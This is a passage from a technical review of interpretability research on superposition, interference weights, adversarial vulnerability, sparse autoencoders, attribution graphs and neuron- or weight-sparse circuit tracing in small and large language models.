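Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to an unintended effect of the network's design. The network had a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, and it passed the features through a fixed random embedding whose directions overlapped slightly. Together these made the task equivalent to learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where M is a matrix that mixes each feature into the targets for others. The advantage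 came from the Mx term. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared, and a network already trained with M reverted to the simple solution when they trained it further without M. They included "probably" in the title because they could not fully explain the original network.

The criticism doesn't apply directly to the 2022 absolute-value model, which has no residual connection or random embedding. But it removes a result that seemed to support the same conclusion, and it shows that a lower loss than the simple solution's does not establish computation in superposition. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, criticises the 2022 work more directly. The 2022 model's hidden layer is smaller than its input, so the set-up cannot easily separate computation in superposition from compressed computation.

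Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then found a version that does seem to work. (Heimersheim also co-wrote the two earlier papers in the dispute.) They removed the residual connection and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. This penalizes large errors more heavily, so ignoring half the features greatly increases the loss. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 1/28 of the simple solution's.

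In this network, each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 of these sets. To test this account, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations produced by one feature and placed them on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tried, the strongest output switched to the second feature. Sharing neurons does make the network's outputs systematically too low.

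With squared error, the same network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest. This seems to conflict with the 2022 result, which also used squared error. Some of the difference may be because the 2022 absolute-value model has a ReLU on its outputs to remove interference, and this network doesn't. The experiments make it likely that small networks can learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on details of the task, the network's design and the loss.

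Errors from one layer feed into the next, so Hänni and colleagues alternated layers that compute with layers that correct errors in the features. Evidence from large models is more limited. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites a study in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim perturbed large language models and found signs of such error correction.

### Interference between weights

Circuit analysis requires finding both the features and the connections between them. If an earlier feature i writes along direction wᵢ and a later feature j reads along direction rⱼ, the effective connection from i to j, called a virtual weight, is rⱼ · wᵢ, with any matrices in between multiplied in. Because features in superposition have overlapping directions, some virtual weights will connect unrelated features.

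*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) demonstrated this by treating the storage model as a very simple circuit. The circuit's task is to connect each feature only to itself, and its virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. With 100 features and 20 dimensions, there are 10,000 virtual weights. Ideally, the 100 that connect a feature to itself would be 1 and the other 9,900 would be 0. That ideal matrix has rank 100, but WᵀW has rank at most 20, so the network can't match it. If all 100 feature directions have length 1, the unwanted weights must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2.

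Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of these interference weights. One is the difference between the observed and ideal weights. The other is any weight whose removal leaves the loss the same or lowers it. When they trained the toy model twice from different random starts, the useful weights were large in both runs, while the interference weights were unrelated between runs. In this model, ignoring small weights would remove most of the interference. But in an earlier Anthropic study of a language model, useful and apparently useless weights overlapped in size, and Olah and colleagues built a more complicated toy model that behaves the same way. They described all of this as preliminary and asked readers to hold it with low confidence.

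Interference weights matter most to anyone who wants to describe a network's circuits in general, rather than explain one output at a time. Anthropic designed its attribution graphs, which explain single outputs, largely to avoid these weights. Testing every weight in a big model would take an enormous amount of computation, because ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues thought researchers could probably ignore interference weights when checking whether a model is aligned, but were not fully convinced.

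Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for these weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its neurons with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP layer using sparse features. They then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between input tokens (words or pieces of words), positions, features and output tokens.

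One example comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" promotes the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make predictions worse. This is good evidence that interference weights exist in trained language models, because both ends of the connection are known tokens and the result doesn't depend on whether the researchers picked the right features.

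A weight's size was a poor guide to whether it was useful. The "utions" weight was harmful, but the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text were among its most helpful. Turner and colleagues therefore measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

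Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. (A nat is a unit of prediction error. This model's loss was 3.38 nats per token, and random guessing would give 8.32.) But cutting the number of weights to roughly that of the original model, about 1% of the total, made performance much worse.

Most weights are dispensable, but the rest are still hard to interpret. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% helped on average, though many of these effects were tiny or indistinguishable from zero. Even the statistically clear cases would amount to tens of millions of weights across the model. Turner and colleagues estimated that 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the model's original parameter count.

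They concluded that removing interference is necessary for reading a network's circuits as a whole, but does not by itself produce a sparse, readable model. They suspect the units are the problem. Expressing a rule such as "a token that ends a word leads to one that begins a word" takes a huge number of weights if each unit is a single token, but very few if each unit is a group of tokens, such as all those that end words. They haven't found such units, and some of their transcoder features were still polysemantic.

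### Adversarial examples

Interference weights are harmless most of the time because few features are active at once. But an attacker can choose inputs that change many features slightly, each in the direction that pushes the output the same way, so that the small errors add up.

In the storage model without superposition, changing the input by a small distance d can move a feature's output by at most d. With 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, a change of the same size can move it by up to √5 × d, ignoring the bias and the output ReLU. The squared error is then five times as large, which matches the number of features per dimension.

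Elhage and colleagues found this relationship in trained networks. When attacks could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks as large as 80% of the input's length. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to guess how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations that don't involve it.

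Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, tested this mechanism in small classifiers. Their gradient-based attacks pointed almost exactly in the directions predicted from the overlaps between classes. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, the learned directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. This is strong evidence that superposition can make such networks vulnerable, but whether it explains adversarial vulnerability in general remains open.

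In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) asked why training against attacks reduces superposition in toy models. Elimadi used a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and made 30 features strong and 70 weak. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The set-up makes this outcome rather likely, because the paper's formula allows attacks with a size of around 1, while the weak features never exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could easily overwhelm them.

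Results from image classifiers only partly support the idea that superposition causes vulnerability to adversarial attacks. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer represents, based on how evenly activity is spread over the features the autoencoders find. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower this number. It did so for hard tasks or small networks, but for easy tasks and networks with spare capacity, the number rose while the networks became more robust. The estimate depends on the autoencoder having found the right features, which nobody can check in a real classifier. It also doesn't measure how much the features overlap, so a network could represent more features and still arrange them in a way that is harder to attack.

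## What replaced the neuron as the unit of analysis, and whether it had to

"Toy Models of Superposition" proposed three ways to get a full list of a model's features, and Anthropic's interpretability team tried all three. Within about a year, the team had given up on training models without superposition and turned to finding features after training. Those features replaced neurons in its circuit analysis. By 2026, other researchers had evidence that neurons work better for tracing circuits than this history would suggest.

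### Training without superposition

A penalty on the total size of the hidden activations easily removes superposition from a toy network, but raises the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected that removing it from a language model would greatly hurt performance, but pointed out that computation limits a model more than the number of neurons does. A mixture-of-experts model divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks on each input, so it can have many more neurons for the same computation, and its features should have less need to share them. Elhage and colleagues also thought that a model without superposition would be useful for research even if it performed badly, because its features could serve as a ground truth for studying ordinary models.

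Anthropic had already tried changing the activation function. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with SoLU, a function that multiplies each neuron's value by a weight that is close to 1 for the most active neuron in the layer and close to 0 for much weaker ones. In blinded tests, more of the neurons seemed understandable on quick inspection, with little or no loss of performance. But the paper also reports evidence that SoLU may make some features easier to read by "hiding" others, which then become even harder to find.

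Jermyn and colleagues (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, had more success on a small scale. They found that a toy network could reach either a monosemantic or a polysemantic solution depending on how it was trained, and they used the neurons' biases to make the monosemantic one more likely. Neurons also became more monosemantic when layers were wider or features were sparser, although sparser features had the opposite effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

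Anthropic then trained models with the greatest possible sparsity, in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explained why with a small example.

Suppose a model has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't, and every input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D. Each feature determines a different next token. Language models train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give the correct token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly, but in the other three-quarters of cases it must split its prediction among three tokens, at a loss of ln 3. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the model always has two tokens to choose between,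 at a loss of ln 2.

| Neuron fires for | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error of the same predictions |
|---|---|---|
| A only | (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A or B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.5 |

Cross-entropy loss is lower when one neuron has two meanings, while squared error is the same either way. As with rotated features, the neuron is polysemantic without superposition, because no later part of the model can distinguish A from B. A neuron's on-off state carries the most information when the neuron fires half the time, so if each feature is rare, assigning many of them to one neuron lets it carry more information.

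Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce a fully monosemantic language model. Their example supports a narrower conclusion because it has fewer neurons than features. With three neurons, the model could use one each for features A, B and C, represent D by leaving all three inactive, and gain nothing by mixing features. The example shows that preventing superposition is not enough to make neurons monosemantic when there are too few of them, but it doesn't rule out a monosemantic model with enough neurons.

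### Sparse autoencoders

In May, a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) had the title "Attacking Superposition with Dictionary Learning", another name for sparse coding. The method that Bricken and colleagues settled on was the sparse autoencoder, which is roughly the storage model turned around. It takes the activations of a trained network and tries to recover a larger number of features from them:

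f = ReLU(E(h − c) + b)  and  h′ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here h is the vector of neuron activations, E is a learned matrix, b and c are learned biases, and each dᵢ is a learned direction of length 1. The encoder computes the feature values f, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the activations. Training minimises

|h − h′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The squared term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The sum penalises feature activity and pushes most of the values to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. If the directions could be any length, the autoencoder could reduce the activity penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions. Because the reconstruction loss is a squared error, Bricken and colleagues did not expect it to favour mixed features as cross-entropy does.

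More powerful sparse coding methods exist, but they might recover features that the network itself can't extract. Exact recovery is computationally intractable in general, so the network is certainly not doing it. An autoencoder's encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so it is about as good at extracting features as the network is.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using activations from 8 billion data points. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features and mostly studied one with 4,096.

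One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron matches the feature. Its direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron that correlates with it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages. An autoencoder trained on a second transformer with different initial random weights learned a very similar feature (correlation 0.91).

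To compare typical features with typical neurons, one of the paper's co-authors rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from the whole range of activation instead of only the strongest. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented. The median feature scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. Anthropic's model Claude also wrote explanations of features and neurons, then used them to predict which output tokens each one promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where random guessing would score 50%.

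These tests show that people and models can describe the features, but they don't measure how much of the layer the features capture. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer provides. With the largest autoencoder, trained with a weaker sparsity penalty, it kept 94.5%. They warned against reading the 79% as the share of the layer they understood, because there may be many rare features that each contribute very little to the loss, and some of the features they found were probably still polysemantic at low activations.

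### How many features there are

The number of features depended on the size of the autoencoder. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three did: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that decodes to ordinary text. With 16,384, there were many more. In a larger autoencoder, over a hundred features responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

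Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has some ideal set of features arranged in tight clusters, and that a small autoencoder finds one summary feature per cluster. If so, researchers needn't find the correct number of features, because a small set still gives a useful overview. But a complete list of features, which Elhage and colleagues wanted for safety, would be much harder to define.

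Splitting also revealed a gap in the 2022 theory. In the storage model, features that never occur together end up in opposite directions. The letter and digit features for base64 mostly fire on different tokens, yet similar features like these have directions separated by small angles. Bricken and colleagues suggested that this is because such features lead to similar predictions. For example, every feature that responds to a full stop should promote tokens that begin with a space and a capital letter, whatever the context. The features in the toy models had no such shared effects. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their basic theory was "missing an important dimension of the problem" because it did not adequately address highly correlated features and features with similar effects.

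### Almost random directions

High interpretability scores don't prove that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, that design recovered nearly all of them, while the other three still recovered almost none.

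They then trained autoencoders on Google's language model Gemma 2 2B in which every direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8:

| Test | Ordinary training | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
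| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This finding is less damning than the phrase "near random" makes it sound. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have one of 0.6 to some other, learned direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 can reflect a lot of learning. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6. The frozen autoencoders still detected concepts as well as ordinary autoencoders did in some settings, probably because some of their tens of thousands of features will match any given concept by chance.

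Korznikov and colleagues presented their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on autoencoders. The results still weaken the case that Bricken and colleagues made from ratings and explanations. The experiments in which removing a feature changed the model's predictions appropriately are better evidence, although the fact-editing test shows that nearly random directions can also have useful effects.

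### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, used learned features to trace circuits in much larger models. The researchers replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. For a single prompt, they held the attention patterns fixed and calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared to use separate groups of features to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

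Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) noted in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that these graphs are limited to one prompt at a time and do not fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* finds, in a toy model with known circuits, that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that produce the same behaviour. A graph could then predict the right answer while leaving out the intermediate reasoning that researchers wanted to find.

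### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* whether circuit tracing had needed to stop using neurons. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, a model should prefer "does" to "do". They scored each neuron's contribution to this preference, kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, and fixed the rest at their average values. If the circuit is good, the model keeps the preference when all the other neurons are fixed and loses it when only the circuit's neurons are fixed.

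Neurons had done badly in earlier comparisons with autoencoder features, partly because of where researchers measured them. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations and then multiplies them by the down-projection matrix to produce its output. Earlier work used the coordinates of this output as its "neurons", although the output has no privileged basis. Measuring the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

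Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with a better scoring method, RelP. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's value in steps from its value on a contrasting sentence to its actual value, and averages the output's sensitivity to the neuron across the steps. This is slow, and noisy in deep networks. RelP instead replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the given sentence, for instance by holding attention patterns fixed. A neuron's score is then the change in its value multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, which takes a single backward pass to compute. They still tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

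With both changes, about 200 neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect results, which is close to the number of autoencoder features needed. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons, though the figure of 200 counts the same neuron separately at each token position.

They also repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of Llama. Their method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found with features in a different model. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

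None of this shows that the neurons have single meanings. The agreement test uses only four sentence templates, so a neuron that tracks plural subjects there could also respond to chemical formulas without affecting the result. Some forms of superposition would also produce small circuits. In the toy network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained, each feature needs only a few neurons, but all of those neurons also serve other features. Some neurons in the Dallas circuit may have broader meanings too. The description of one neuron in the "Dallas" group is mainly about Houston, and the description of one in the "say Austin" group is words ending in "un".

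Arora and colleagues undermined the practical argument that circuits made of neurons would be far too large to use. Neurons are also exact, whereas an autoencoder leaves part of the activations unexplained. Their result doesn't conflict with the low ratings that neurons received in 2023, which came from a very different model and covered each neuron's behaviour on all kinds of text. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer MLP designs may also have made neurons sparser, but they did not test this. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

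### Training for sparse connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI returned to the idea of training a more interpretable model from the start. Anthropic's attempts had limited how many neurons could be active, whereas Gao and colleagues mainly limited the connections between neurons. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes this as a simple way to be sure a model has no interference weights.

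They trained the models on Python code and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit has one neuron that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and then copies its type.

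Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. From this, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The prediction held in both the isolated circuit and the complete model, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. A correct prediction about new inputs is much stronger evidence for a circuit than its small size.

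The sparse models did not become fully monosemantic. Some neurons had one meaning across all the training data, but the circuits for harder tasks still spread concepts over several units that also did other things. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way. As a partial remedy, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with learned maps between their activations. In early tests, changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and mapping the change to the ordinary model made it much more likely to use the other kind of mark.

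Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main finding that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but found serious problems with how Gao and colleagues extract them. Their method searches for a set of units that performs well on a task when all the others are held fixed. Drori tested the method on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The method found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned to do this. The circuit for the equivalent real task, choosing between "he" and "she", had about 10 units.

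Drori also found units whose meaning changed when the rest of the network was held fixed. One unit separated questions from statements in the extracted circuit but not in the full model. On another task, the model had to choose a pronoun to match the first of two names. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences in which the names had opposite genders. Many of these circuits failed almost completely when the genders matched, while the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. The circuits evidently used a shortcut that the full model didn't rely on.

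Drori mostly set the unused units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their average values. Drori conceded that using averages might have given more faithful circuits. The criticism applies to the extraction method, not to sparse training. It probably applies less to Arora and colleagues, who chose neurons by their estimated contribution instead of searching directly for a set that performs well. A commenter on Drori's post suspected that recent neuron-level work has the same problem but had not checked.

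*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether single weights have an understandable role across the whole range of training text, rather than only in circuits for narrow tasks. The broader test matters because a weight may do one thing in one circuit and something else in another. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models passed, far more than in the ordinary models used for comparison.
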